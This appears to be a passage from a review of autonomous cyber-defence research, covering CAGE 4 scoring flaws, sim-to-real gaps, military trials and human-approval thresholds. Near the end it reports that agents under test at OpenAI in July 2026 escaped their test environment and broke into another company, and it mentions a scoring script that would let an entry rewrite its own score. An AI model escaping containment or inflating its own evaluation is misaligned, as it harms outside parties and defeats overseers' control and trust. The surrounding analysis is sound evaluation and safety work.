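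These results are discouraging, but the experiment was meant to measure how much training runs differ, not to produce the most robust defender possible. The researchers kept KEEP's original learning rates and started from a policy already specialised for the stock attacker. Training from scratch on a mixture of attackers might work much better.

Even a larger gain against Wrecker would not establish lasting robustness, because the audit tested each retrained policy only against the attacker it had just trained on. To show that the improvement lasts, researchers would have to freeze the new defender, train another attacker against it, and check that losses stay low and that the defender can still handle the stock attacker. A double-oracle algorithm repeats this process every round, but the audit and *TRIDENT* both stop before the second attacker, so neither shows whether lasting robustness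 is possible. McDonald's tests of his final defender against new attackers give some reason for optimism, but his game was far smaller than CAGE 4.

The amount of training required in such a race may favour the attacker. Masukawa and colleagues retrained KEEP for 250 million simulator steps (500,000 episodes of 500 steps), while training an attacker to break it took 1.2 million, about one two-hundredth as many. This comparison leaves out the language model's earlier training and the much greater computation it needs for each update. A defender could also continue from its previous policy instead of starting again. Even so, if every new attacker forces a long retraining run, the defender will spend much of its time vulnerable to an attack that someone has already found.

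## What a benchmark score measures

The losses in the previous section are differences between CAGE 4 scores, and most claims that one learned team is better than another are based on such differences. Rice and colleagues came to doubt these scores while studying how much a supervisor could add to a trained defender. Their software recorded the orders the supervisor gave each agent and what the simulator did. Their November 2026 preprint covers one benchmark, two learned defenders and a scripted supervisor. The code and data are public, but other researchers have had little time to check the work.

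They began by running the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, four times each, for 100 episodes a time:

| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores fall inside the intervals, so the audit gives no reason to doubt the numbers themselves. Its criticisms concern what they mean.

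### Orders that disappear

Under TTCP's rulebook, agents must wait for one action to finish before starting another, but the simulator does not enforce this. If an order arrives while the agent is busy, the program discards it without queueing it or reporting an error. The agent continues its earlier action, and the log shows "Sleep" for that step, as if no order had been given.

The simulator subtracts one point from the team's score each time an agent or supervisor orders a restoration, even if the order is discarded. Suppose an agent starts restoring a server and repeats the order on each of the next four steps because the alert is still there. The server is restored once, but the team loses five points. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four such repeated orders and found that the team lost a point for each.

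An agent could avoid this if it knew that it was busy, but the lists of numbers that the challenge supplies as standard observations don't include this information, so the agent would have to keep track of how long each action takes. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get the information from elsewhere in the simulator and wait while they are busy. When the researchers switched off this waiting in the trained policies, KEEP's average loss against the stock attacker rose from 187 to 287 points, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 282.

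H-MARL Expert's agents carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes whether the precaution was on or off, so the network was just as well defended. The whole 146-point increase in measured loss came from penalties for restorations that never ran. A team's measured loss can therefore double without any change in the actions it carries out.

Rice and colleagues also found signs of the problem in published work. *Large Language Models Are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender whose instructions left out the Sleep action to keep it active. The paper groups 499 of the defender's decisions from one episode by the reasons the model gave. In one group of 101, the typical reason was that a decoy was still being set up, but the model ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator would have discarded any such order that reached a busy agent.

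### When the order comes from a supervisor

Discarded orders matter most for supervision. Suppose an analyst notices a compromised server that the defender has missed and clicks "restore". If the agent responsible is still restoring another machine, the order is discarded. The analyst sees no error and may assume that the server will soon be clean.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect with a script in place of the analyst. The script could see which machines red actually held and ordered the agents to restore them, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. One version sent each order immediately, and the other waited until the agent was idle. Against Wrecker, the hand-written attacker from the previous section, KEEP's agents carried out 60.5% of the immediate orders, compared with 35.8% for H-MARL Expert's agents, which are busy more of the time. When the script waited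 for idle agents, both teams carried out about 99% of the orders.

The table shows how many points per episode the teams gained when the supervisor waited:

| Defender and attacker | Gain from waiting | From the restoration charge | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, stock attacker | 25.3 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| H-MARL Expert, stock attacker | 27.6 | 20.6 | 7.0 |
| KEEP, Wrecker | 172.7 | 11.8 | 160.9 |
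| H-MARL Expert, Wrecker | 316.3 | 20.9 | 295.3 |

Against the stock attacker, much of the gain comes only from lower charges. H-MARL Expert's remaining 7 points have a 95% interval from 1.1 to 12.9, but they cannot be distinguished from zero once we allow for the count of restorations, which can miss up to one per agent in each episode. Against Wrecker, nearly all of the gain reflects what happened on the network. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of losing an order, because the script sent nothing for 32 steps even after an order had vanished, and a supervisor who noticed and tried again would lose less.

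The charge can also make a supervisor with perfect information appear to worsen the defence. Against the stock attacker, immediate orders lowered H-MARL Expert's average by 24 points and KEEP's by 13 (though KEEP's drop could be chance), even though every order named a machine that red held. Without the charge, the same orders improved both teams' results by more than 20 points.

The researchers had been misled in a similar way themselves. For the first month of the study, their software did not check whether agents were busy. They have since withdrawn or weakened three conclusions from that period, all from tests against Wrecker:

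| Earlier conclusion | Orders sent at once | Orders sent to idle agents |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert benefits less from supervision than KEEP | Supervisor recovers 14% of the extra loss from Wrecker, compared with 49% for KEEP | 59%, compared with 67% |
| Orders help more when spread out than in a burst | Burst scores 194 points lower | Burst scores 163 points higher |
| Decoys hurt a supervised defender | Defender with decoys scores 244 points lower | 41 points lower |

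The burst had looked ineffective because only about 15 of its 77 orders per episode ran. When orders could wait, each one that ran was worth about the same in a burst (11 points) as spread out (13 points). The defender with decoys had been busy more often than the one without, so it had lost more of its supervisor's orders and many of its own.

An interface could also accept a click at any time and hold the order until the agent is free. This worked as well as waiting to decide for KEEP, but scored about 30 points lower for H-MARL Expert, possibly because a different machine needed restoring most by then.

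None of this shows how well a person would supervise these defenders. A human analyst would lack the script's perfect information but could notice that a server was still infected and repeat the order.

### The price of a restoration

A restoration that runs normally also incurs the extra one-point penalty, on top of any work that users lose while the machine is unavailable. The rulebook's tables omit this penalty, although Singh and colleagues mention it in their paper.

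KEEP orders about 77 restorations per episode against the stock attacker, and H-MARL Expert orders about 37. The restoration charge makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL Expert's. In the audit's own runs, the two teams are 50.9 points apart. The charge accounts for 40.3 of those points, and everything in the reward tables accounts for the other 11 or so.

H-MARL Expert's lead may still reflect a real advantage, because needless restorations disrupt real networks too and it is reasonable to penalize them. But the size of the lead depends mainly on the size of the penalty, which the designers could have set at half a point or two points. Removing the penalty from the scores wouldn't give a fair comparison, because defenders trained under a different penalty might restore more or less often.

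How many of KEEP's restorations count as needless depends on the definition used. Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of them were on machines that red held just before the restoration finished. When they instead counted a restoration as correct if there had been an alert about the machine since its last clean-up, the figure for the same restorations rose to 71.6%. Many alerts are false, so the second figure partly measures how often KEEP responds to false alarms. *ACDZero* reports a precision of 61% for KEEP and 71% for its own agent but does not define what counts as correct. That 10-point difference is much smaller than the 26-point difference between Rice and colleagues' two figures for KEEP.

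### How much of a score is chance

KEEP draws each action at random from the probabilities in its policy. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the environment but not for these draws, so running it twice on the same episodes gives different scores. In one case, two runs of the same two episodes averaged −196.5 and −181.

To see how much this matters, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 episodes with four different policy seeds. When only the policy seed changed, the score for an episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The underlying differences between episodes, such as a larger network or an easier start for red, had a standard deviation of 21.03. Variances are the squares of these figures, so the share due to KEEP's own draws is

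$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} = \frac{3527}{3969} \approx 88.9\%.$$

This share includes everything that follows from a draw. If KEEP happens to analyse one machine instead of another at step 20, red may get through and the remaining 480 steps will go differently. The estimate is not very precise (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%), and a few extreme episodes affect it strongly. It falls to 72% without the five most variable ones.

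The two variances also give the uncertainty of a whole score. Together they imply a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3969} = 63$ points for one episode, so the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of

$$\frac{63}{\sqrt{100}} = 6.3.$$

Only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. If both entries' scores were as noisy as KEEP's, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 6.3 \approx 8.9$ points. Two identical defenders would then finish at least 4.65 points apart in about 60% of comparisons. Each entry would need about 1,400 episodes, instead of 100, for a gap of that size to be statistically significant.

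The leaderboard does not show how much the leading entries' scores varied, and their hand-written rules may have involved no random choices. If so, rerunning the same 100 episodes would give the same scores, but a different set of episodes would change them, so the order of the first two places would still be uncertain. The gap of about 51 points between H-MARL Expert and KEEP is much too large to come from this kind of variation.

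Repeated runs of the same defender can look convincingly different. The averages of two of the KEEP runs differed by 14.9 points. In another comparison of identical copies, one beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, which would be statistically significant under a standard test.

An operator might want to remove the randomness so that the defender behaves predictably. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always choose its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552. Published scores do not show whether the defender sampled its actions or always chose the most probable one.

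### Training the same defender again

All of these runs use one trained copy of KEEP. Training a new copy adds another source of variation, and the released training program makes that variation hard to study. The program doesn't fix the seeds of the processes that play the episodes, so nobody can repeat a training run exactly. It also starts every update from the same network layout and trains on only five of the 25 episodes it generates for each update.

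Rice and colleagues repaired the seeding, supplied new layouts and trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. They stopped training after 2,000 updates, about where improvement ends according to a comment in the program. The three copies scored −317, −219 and −190, compared with −191 for the released version. The best and worst copies differed by 127 points, more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

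Two of the three training runs were still improving at the end, so part of the spread may reflect how quickly they learned. Nobody recorded how long the released version trained or whether its developers chose it from several attempts, so we can't tell whether it was a lucky run. If researchers trained KEEP once, got −317, and compared it with a new method that scored −190, they might credit the method with an improvement that a different seed could have produced. Further training has the same problem, as the mixed results of retraining KEEP against the milder version of Wrecker showed.

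When training stops can also change which version scores higher. On one seed, a copy trained on a single layout scored better than one trained on new layouts at four checkpoints in a row, but finished 70 points behind. In a different test, copies of KEEP trained without the rule that makes busy agents wait were ahead on all four seeds after 100 updates, but behind on all four from 200 to 400 updates.

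One possible reason is how the training program assigns credit. It skips the steps in which an agent is busy and adds the reward from those steps to the agent's next decision. If a restoration saves an important service before the restoration finishes, the next decision gets the credit. The usual method would credit the decision to restore. Rice and colleagues have not yet tested KEEP with the usual method, so this explanation remains a guess.

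### Sixty-six papers and eleven pitfalls

Weak evaluation is common elsewhere in the field. In *SoK* (February 2026), McFadden, Foley and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to security. They looked for 11 pitfalls, from incomplete descriptions of the task to unrealistic assumptions about deployment. Two reviewers judged each paper and initially agreed on 81.5% of the judgements.

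Every paper had at least two of the pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. That average includes partial cases. Counting only the pitfalls that the reviewers marked as fully present gives about 3.0 per paper, which is less dramatic but still poor. Among the most common were:

- no clear evidence that training had settled (71% of papers, including partial cases);
- too little attention to variation between training runs (67%);
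- failure to deal with opponents or conditions that change over time (55%).

The review excluded multi-agent systems, and only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence. Its percentages therefore don't apply directly to CAGE 4 teams.

McFadden and colleagues also ran experiments to show what some of the pitfalls can do. For network defence they used MiniCAGE, the fast rewrite of CAGE Challenge 2, with a single defender. They first changed which side moves first in each step:

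| Order in training | Score when red moves first | Score when blue moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Red first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Blue first | −72.7 | −17.2 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 |

A defender that trained moving first lost about four times as much when it moved second. Attackers and defenders on a real network do not take turns, so a policy that depends on move order has learned a feature of the simulator. McDonald had noticed the same kind of dependence in his self-play agents.

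Changing the attacker had a similar effect. A defender trained against B-line scored −19.0 against B-line but −104.1 against Meander. A defender trained against both scored −40.2 against B-line and −79.2 against Meander. In a test that mixed the two attackers, the defender trained against both averaged −60.2 and the one trained only against B-line averaged −61.4, so mixed training made the scores more even but did not clearly improve the average.

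The researchers also trained 20 defenders with each of four PPO settings, and changing a single setting greatly affected the final score. They recommend at least five training runs for any published result, and preferably 20 or more. By that standard, the audit's three new copies of KEEP are too few to show how often retraining goes badly, though they are enough to show that it can.

### Making scores comparable

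Rice and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when these details are missing. *HC-MARL* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of −146.2 for a new team of defenders, but another of its tables shows about 232 restorations per episode. With a one-point penalty for each, the restorations alone would subtract more points than the team reportedly lost in total. Either the score leaves out this penalty or the team restored much less often in the runs that produced the score. The team also had seven low-level defenders where the benchmark has five, and the paper compared it with H-MARL Meta instead of the stronger H-MARL Expert.

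To prevent such confusion, the audit proposes that every published score should come with five disclosures:

1. The exact policy file and code version, and whether the policy is a released copy or a retrained one.
2. How the policy chose its actions, which seeds and how many episodes the evaluation used, and what any "±" figure measures.
3. What the researchers scored, by what rule and in which scenario.
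4. Which attacker the defender faced.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders given or actions carried out, how many restorations there were of each kind, and whether all the agents' orders were subject to the charge.

Making these five disclosures would take about a paragraph in a paper and would make scores much easier to compare, but it would not make them better evidence of security. Even with all five, readers could not have predicted from KEEP's score against the stock attacker how badly KEEP would do against Wrecker.

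Better logs would help explain scores. The challenge's evaluation script does not save the reward or the true state of the network at each step, so nobody can tell from its output which decisions lost points. Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah (2026), in *CybORGView*, argue that rewards alone do not show how an agent behaves. Their viewing tool for CAGE Challenge 2 shows, step by step, the true state of each machine beside what the defender believes. It does not yet support teams, and the paper does not test whether using it helps people build better defenders. A version for CAGE 4 would also need to show discarded orders, which do not occur in CAGE Challenge 2 because each action finishes in a single step.

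The benchmark's maintainers knew about some of these issues. In April 2024, Mitchell Kiely, who led the challenge, confirmed on its public issue tracker that the simulator ignores new orders to a busy blue agent, and said this was intended. In another discussion that spring, about the simulator's inconsistent tracking of restoration costs, the maintainers wrote that they would probably leave the code unchanged because changing it would have made it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. They said they would update the documentation instead.

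Leaving the code unchanged is sensible because it keeps old scores comparable, but the reward tables should still list the penalty. It was still missing from them in the October 2025 version that Rice and colleagues audited. The maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. They have also not answered a report that the evaluation script adds up whatever reward a submission's own code returns, which would let an entry rewrite its own score. The audit does not identify any entry that did so.

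## From simulation to real equipment

Even a carefully measured score describes only how a defender behaves in a simulator. Real machines, users and attackers differ from simulated ones, and information about them reaches the defender differently. Hicks and colleagues split the sim-to-real gap into these two parts.

### Two parts of the gap

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. Suppose a company's backup server copies every file to another site at two in the morning. If the simulator doesn't include backups, a defender trained in it may mistake the first real one for data theft and isolate the server.

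An agent trained on the real network would have no virtualisation gap, but it could still have a modelling gap, which comes from how the designers turn the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Participants in the November 2025 workshop behind the guidelines complained about "magic" observations, facts available in the simulator that no monitoring tool could reliably report, such as whether red controls a machine. A defender that depends on such a fact loses it in real use, however closely the simulator copies the network.

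Timing can also cause a modelling gap, because the discount factor $\gamma$ applies per step, regardless of how long the step lasts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one-minute steps, a loss that is an hour away keeps $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%, of its weight. With ten-second steps, it keeps $0.99^{360}$, or about 3%. Shortening the steps so that the defender can react faster therefore also makes the defender more short-sighted, unless $\gamma$ is raised to compensate.

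The main recommendations are:

| Part of the environment | Gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and network | Virtualisation | Check a fast simulator against an emulated or real network |
| Attackers | Virtualisation | Go beyond fixed scripts to attackers that vary, switch strategy or learn |
| Users | Virtualisation | Base their behaviour on real logs where possible |
| Observations | Modelling | Include only what real monitoring tools can report |
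| Actions | Modelling | Match real operations, block impossible choices and make the effects visible |
| Timing | Modelling | Let actions overlap and take different lengths of time |
| Reward | Modelling | Reward a few outcomes that are close to the real goal |

Hicks and colleagues also advise starting with a small problem that keeps the structure of the full one, and adding realism in stages. The advice on rewards rests partly on the sparse-reward experiments by Bates and colleagues, which had mixed results in MiniCAGE. The advice on timing is hard to follow with current tools. The guidelines' example of a continuous-time simulator has so far worked only on a very small problem.

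All of this advice is for single agents, and the guidelines leave teams to future work. Teams add at least one timing problem, because a teammate's message that arrives on schedule in the simulators may arrive on a real network after the receiver has already acted.

### What the physical trials measured

The ARCD programme tested several defenders outside their simulators. The best-described trial is of the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA), which the security company Exalens developed. VIRA is meant to give first aid to equipment in the field, where there may be no security specialist, until a full repair is possible. It analyses alerts and either contains the attack itself or recommends an action that a non-expert can understand.

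VIRA translates alerts from any system into the same fixed set of criteria to narrow the modelling gap. The policy trains on these criteria and never receives the raw details of a particular network, which should make the policy easier to move to another network.

The researchers trained VIRA in simulation and then connected it to a physical testbed with internet-connected sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. They launched a real attack and published three of VIRA's responses:

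| Stage of the attack | VIRA's response | Why the researchers judged it suitable |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sets up a hidden channel to control a machine | Dismisses the alert, then blocks one type of connection to the target | The block was precise |
| The machine scans the network | Applies an extended block | The machine had already shown malicious activity |
| The attacker guesses passwords for remote login | Dismisses the alert, then blocks one type of connection to the target | The block was precise |

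The researchers describe these actions as comparable to those of a human defender. This seems to be their own judgement, because they don't describe a human facing the same attack. They also don't report response times, the rate of false alarms or how much the blocks interrupted the equipment's normal work. In two of the three stages, VIRA first dismissed the alert about a genuine attack. The researchers' comparison covers only the block that followed, and a stricter judge might have counted the dismissal as a mistake.

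Three suitable responses are also very few. Even if they were VIRA's only responses and were independent of one another, a defender that responded badly 63% of the time would get all three right in about 5% of trials. The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can receive real alerts and carry out real blocks at machine speed, an important engineering result, but how often it would respond suitably is still unknown.

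Later reports describe more ambitious trials but give even fewer measurements. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led this part of the programme, describes a "cyber first aid agent", apparently VIRA, on a government drone system. Initial field trials integrated the agent with the drones, and more testing was due in January 2025. The engineering company BMT was preparing to install its multi-agent defender, which developed from the maritime study, on equipment that represents a Royal Navy ship's control system.

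A few months later, Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) claimed the world's first demonstration of autonomous defence in a representative military industrial control system. This is probably the same ship project. If so, it is the most relevant trial for teams of defenders, but the announcement doesn't report how many attacks the agents faced or how many they stopped.

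A separate ARCD project trained agents in the PrimAITE simulator and moved them to PalisAIDE, a more realistic range of virtual machines. According to Hicks and colleagues, the transfer had some success but took a lot of engineering. QinetiQ, the defence company that ran the programme's testing, reports in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) that the evaluation found gaps in how the environments were configured. It suggests that more varied training could make the agents more robust, but doesn't say how much performance changed.

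Trained ARCD defenders were also limited by scale. As of 2024, they had successfully protected networks of only up to about twenty nodes, while real networks can have thousands. The newsletter also reports that BAE Systems was working with teams from DARPA's CASTLE programme to test agents against unseen attackers and network layouts, and that Accenture would run ARCD's first exercise with human attackers. Both would be much stronger tests than a scripted attack, but the newsletter gives no results from either.

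### Networks the defender has not seen

Real networks change constantly as people add laptops and replace servers, but an ordinary neural network has a fixed set of inputs and outputs, with none for a new machine. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) call this a critical problem in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report by research centres at the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University. They add that if training takes many months, the computer network and the threats to it may have changed by the time training ends.

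*Beyond CAGE* (2022), by Wolk and colleagues, was an early test. According to *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), it showed that even changing the order of the machines or the connections between them could significantly worsen a defender's performance. King and colleagues' graph design later solved the ordering problem, at least in simulation.

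ARCD researchers have run some tests on networks that the defenders had never seen. In one project, a language model generated 80 small networks, and security specialists checked them for realism. The researchers set aside 20 of these for testing. Defenders trained on 20 other networks did better on the test networks than those trained on one or five. The researchers call this analysis rudimentary.

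A second project used agents that combine their own beliefs about an attack with those of other agents. After training on one nine-node network, they won 93.5% of games on a different nine-node network, only slightly less than the 94.4% won by agents trained on that second network. They won 88.4% when moved to a 50-node network, although the researchers describe this result as preliminary.

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, present a design that works on any size of network without retraining. They call it Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents (TERLA). It decides what to do in three steps:

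1. A graph neural network summarises the agent's part of the network in 70 numbers, however many machines there are.
2. The policy chooses one of five general actions, such as doing nothing or "re-image the most compromised host".
3. A fixed rule finds the machine. One with both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection ranks as most compromised, followed by one with only a suspicious process.

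The policy does not choose among individual machines, so a larger network does not give it more actions to learn. However, the rule cannot account for which machine matters most, because CAGE 4's observations do not include that information.

Dudman and Bull tested TERLA in CAGE 4 over 100 episodes:

| Defenders | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
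| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 | 912 |
| Five separately trained TERLA agents | −2,773 | 917 |
| One TERLA policy copied to all five places | −2,048 | 799 |

The separately trained agents did about as well as ordinary PPO, since a difference of 52 points could easily be due to chance. The copied policy did clearly better, perhaps because it learned from all five parts of the network at once. But these defenders are weak by the benchmark's standards. KEEP's published score is about −194, so the best TERLA team lost more than ten times as many points. TERLA agents cannot change the firewall, which was the main job of four of KEEP's five agents, and they trained for only about a million steps.

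Dudman and Bull tested the single policy on the same five parts of the CAGE 4 network where it had trained, although the number of machines in them varies between episodes. The experiment shows that one policy can run on subnets of different sizes. To show that it can defend a new network, they would have to keep at least one part of the network out of training.

TERLA agents acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO agents. An operator would welcome a defender that interrupts people less, but TERLA agents, unlike the ordinary PPO agents, wait while an earlier action is running. If the count includes orders that the simulator discarded, it exaggerates how often the PPO agents intervened. The PPO agents may also have lost points for discarded restorations. Dudman and Bull tested PPO agents that wait, but they changed the reward at the same time, so the effect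 of waiting alone is unclear.

### Limits around a learned policy

Nobody can train a defender on every network, so designers may also want to restrict what it does in situations its training did not cover. They can write these restrictions as a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that each report whether they have succeeded, failed or are still running. A "sequence" runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

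For example, a designer could put a learned defender inside this tree:

- **Fallback:** try the first branch, and use the second only if it fails.
  - **Sequence:** check that the situation is familiar, check that the proposed action is reversible, then carry it out.
  - **Ask an analyst.**

The learned policy can now act alone only if both checks succeed. An engineer can read the rule and change it without retraining the neural network. According to Potteiger and colleagues, earlier studies used behaviour trees in CAGE Challenge 2 to switch between learned defence policies when the attacker's behaviour changed. Choosing which policy acts is a weaker restriction than the one in this example.

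The first check needs a detector for unfamiliar situations, usually called an out-of-distribution detector. One simple type learns during training to predict the next observation. In use, a large prediction error suggests that the network or the attacker is behaving in a new way. The designer has to choose the error threshold. If it is too high, the detector misses real changes. If it is low enough to flag 1% of ordinary one-minute steps, a single agent will raise about 14 false warnings a day, and a team of five about 72.

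Such a detector can also fail without warning. Molina-Markham and colleagues trained an attacker that hid among ordinary user activity, so its behaviour might look familiar. Wrecker makes only familiar moves, so each observation could look normal even though the pattern over time is dangerous. A harmless software update, on the other hand, can look unfamiliar. A detector is useful for deciding when to be careful, but it cannot show that a familiar-looking situation is safe.

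### Retraining when attackers gain new methods

The October 2026 study by Potteiger and colleagues uses a behaviour tree to set the reward for training an attacker, rather than to limit the defender. The researchers wanted to know what happens to a trained defender when attackers gain abilities that did not exist during its training.

They added two attacks to CAGE Challenge 2. One floods a machine with traffic, which also prevents red from advancing on that machine until the flood stops. The other is a quiet exploit that blue detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. The tree rewards red first for flooding at least three machines as a distraction, then for moving through the network, and finally for repeatedly disrupting the operational server. When the flooding attack is unavailable, the tree skips the first stage.

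Each attacker trained for 1.25 million steps against a fixed defender, and the researchers kept the best of four training runs. They then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the new attacker and the two standard scripts, B-line and Meander. The table gives KEEP's average score over 1,000 episodes and, in brackets, the share of steps in which red disrupted the server:

| New attack methods | Before retraining | After retraining | B-line, after retraining |
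|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) | −17.8 |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) | −19.1 |
| Quiet exploit | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) | −24.9 |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) | −21.2 |

Retraining almost eliminated the disruption but made KEEP somewhat worse against B-line, where its score had been −14.9. The researchers call this decrease marginal, and it is small in points, but KEEP lost 67% more to B-line after retraining against the quiet exploit.

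These results are much better than those of Rice and colleagues, whose retraining recovered at most 12% of KEEP's extra losses to Wrecker. The difference might come from the smaller network, the single defender or the mixture of attackers in training. But like the audit, the new study did not train a new attacker against the retrained defender.

The attacker's reward mattered as much as its new abilities. Attackers trained with the challenge's ordinary scoring disrupted the server in at most 15% of steps against KEEP, so a researcher testing only with those attackers would have seriously underestimated the danger. Against the design that won CAGE Challenge 2, the tree-trained attacker disrupted the server in 66% of steps without any new attack methods.

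On a real network, retraining the defender would be the last step of a long process. Someone would first have to notice the new attack method, add it to the simulator and train a good attacker. Until the retraining was finished, the old policy would still be defending the network, and the operators would have to decide how much it could still do on its own.

### Thresholds for acting alone

Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts from government, industry and universities and found no autonomous defence system in operational use at the time. They point out that an autonomous defender loses its speed advantage if it must wait for human approval at every step. But some actions are risky, such as stopping a service or permanently wiping a user's computer, and even human defenders are rarely allowed to do everything without asking.

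The report recommends that policymakers set thresholds, so that an agent must show more capability and trustworthiness before it may make riskier decisions alone. The levels of automation for self-driving cars could serve as a model. Permissions could also change with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON levels do. The report doesn't propose numerical thresholds, but it lists properties that testing should cover, including whether people can redirect or stop the agent, whether it keeps logs they can review, and whether it works on a network that differs from the one in training.

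Since then, ARCD has produced a method for collecting the evidence. QinetiQ describes a six-phase test process that repeatedly identifies, estimates and updates an agent's main risks. The company demonstrated it on agents trained by another organisation, which is better than having developers test their own agents. Frazer-Nash also tested prototypes with military users to see how the degree of autonomy affects their trust.

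However, QinetiQ still lists frameworks for accepting an agent into service as future work. Its process can help a commander understand an agent's risks better, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable for a given action. The main recommendation from 2023 has therefore been only partly met. Lohn and colleagues also warn that it may be unclear who is legally responsible when an agent does damage by overreacting to a nonexistent threat.

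### The harm of waiting and the harm of a wrong shutdown

Some attacks leave little time for approval. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, attackers disabled computers with malicious software called HermeticWiper. Engineers identified its signature within hours, according to Lohn and colleagues, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and the software was still disabling computers at least a month later. Other attacks are slower, because stealing large files takes time and an intruder may move slowly to stay hidden.

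A simple calculation shows when it is better to act at once. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real. If it is real, waiting for an analyst allows extra damage $D$. If it is false, acting immediately causes harm $C$. Assuming that the analyst always decides correctly, acting at once is better on average when

$$pD > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

Suppose waiting would allow 20 units of damage. If wrongly blocking one connection does 1 unit of damage, the agent should block it whenever $p$ is above about 5%. If wrongly shutting down a ship's propulsion does 400 units, the agent should shut it down on its own only when $p$ is above about 95%. But if the attack could destroy the whole control system within minutes, so that waiting would allow 2,000 units of damage, the threshold for the same shutdown falls to about 17%. The threshold should therefore depend on the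 threat as well as the action, as Lohn and colleagues suggest.

The hardest quantity to estimate is $p$. In the audit of CAGE 4, only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were on machines that red held. If $p$ were 0.456 on a real network, restoring at once would be worthwhile only if a needless restoration did less than about 84% of the harm caused by waiting. If only one alert in a hundred is real, waiting must do at least 99 times as much harm as a needless restoration for restoring at once to be worthwhile. The false-alarm rates needed for this calculation have not been published for any of the physical trials.

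KEEP orders about 77 restorations in a 500-step episode. If an analyst had to approve each one and spent two minutes on it, the approvals would take more than two and a half hours. After dozens of requests, the analyst might also start to approve them without checking.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent take small, reversible actions on its own and require approval for anything that stops an important service or destroys data. VIRA's blocks on single types of connection would count as small and reversible. Several small actions can still add up to a shutdown, especially if an attacker triggers alerts to provoke them. Copies of one policy may also make the same mistake in every zone at once, so a limit on unapproved actions should apply to the whole team as well as to each agent.

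## Language-model agents and the July 2026 intrusion

Most of the attackers and defenders described so far choose from a fixed list of moves, such as "restore this machine". A language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, doesn't need such a list. With the right tools, it can read alerts in plain English, type its own commands and give a reason for each one. Researchers have used language models to write attack programs, as in Trident, and to run defenders. This flexibility also makes the agents harder to contain, because an agent that types commands on a real computer may find a way out of its test environment, whereas a policy in CybORG can do only what the simulator defines. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into another company.

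### Language models as CAGE 4 defenders

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language models beside trained policies in CAGE 4. At each step, their software translated an agent's observation into English, and the model returned an action and a reason. The agents' 8-bit messages had a fixed meaning. Five bits showed which agents' zones malicious activity seemed to come from, two showed how badly the sender's own zone was compromised, and one showed whether the sender was busy.

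The main comparison was between five copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and five KEEP agents that the researchers had retrained to use these messages. The scores are averages over several scripted attackers:

| Team | Average score | Standard deviation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −493 | 95.9 | 45.2 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2,547.2 | 498.8 | 4,704.6 seconds |

Each experiment had only two episodes, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but KEEP was clearly better. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models scored worse than having no defenders at all. Castro and his co-authors think the reward formula measured the network's security poorly in that case, because it counts only lost availability. Their criticism is fair, but disrupting services was this attacker's main purpose.

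The test also put the language models at a disadvantage in other ways. Their instructions did not mention the reward, and each request contained little beyond the current observation and the last action, so the models had almost no memory of earlier alerts. The researchers also chose instructions that gave the model some examples and the role of a cybersecurity expert. In trial runs with a single language-model defender, GPT-4o-mini had scored worst with these instructions, at −3,810, compared with −2,888 with plain instructions. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how newer ones would perform.

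KEEP was about 104 times faster. If the running times cover both episodes, the language models took a little under a second per decision. That delay would hardly matter on a real network, where reinstalling a machine takes minutes. It matters much more for research, because 100 episodes would take about 65 hours and the competition allowed three hours.

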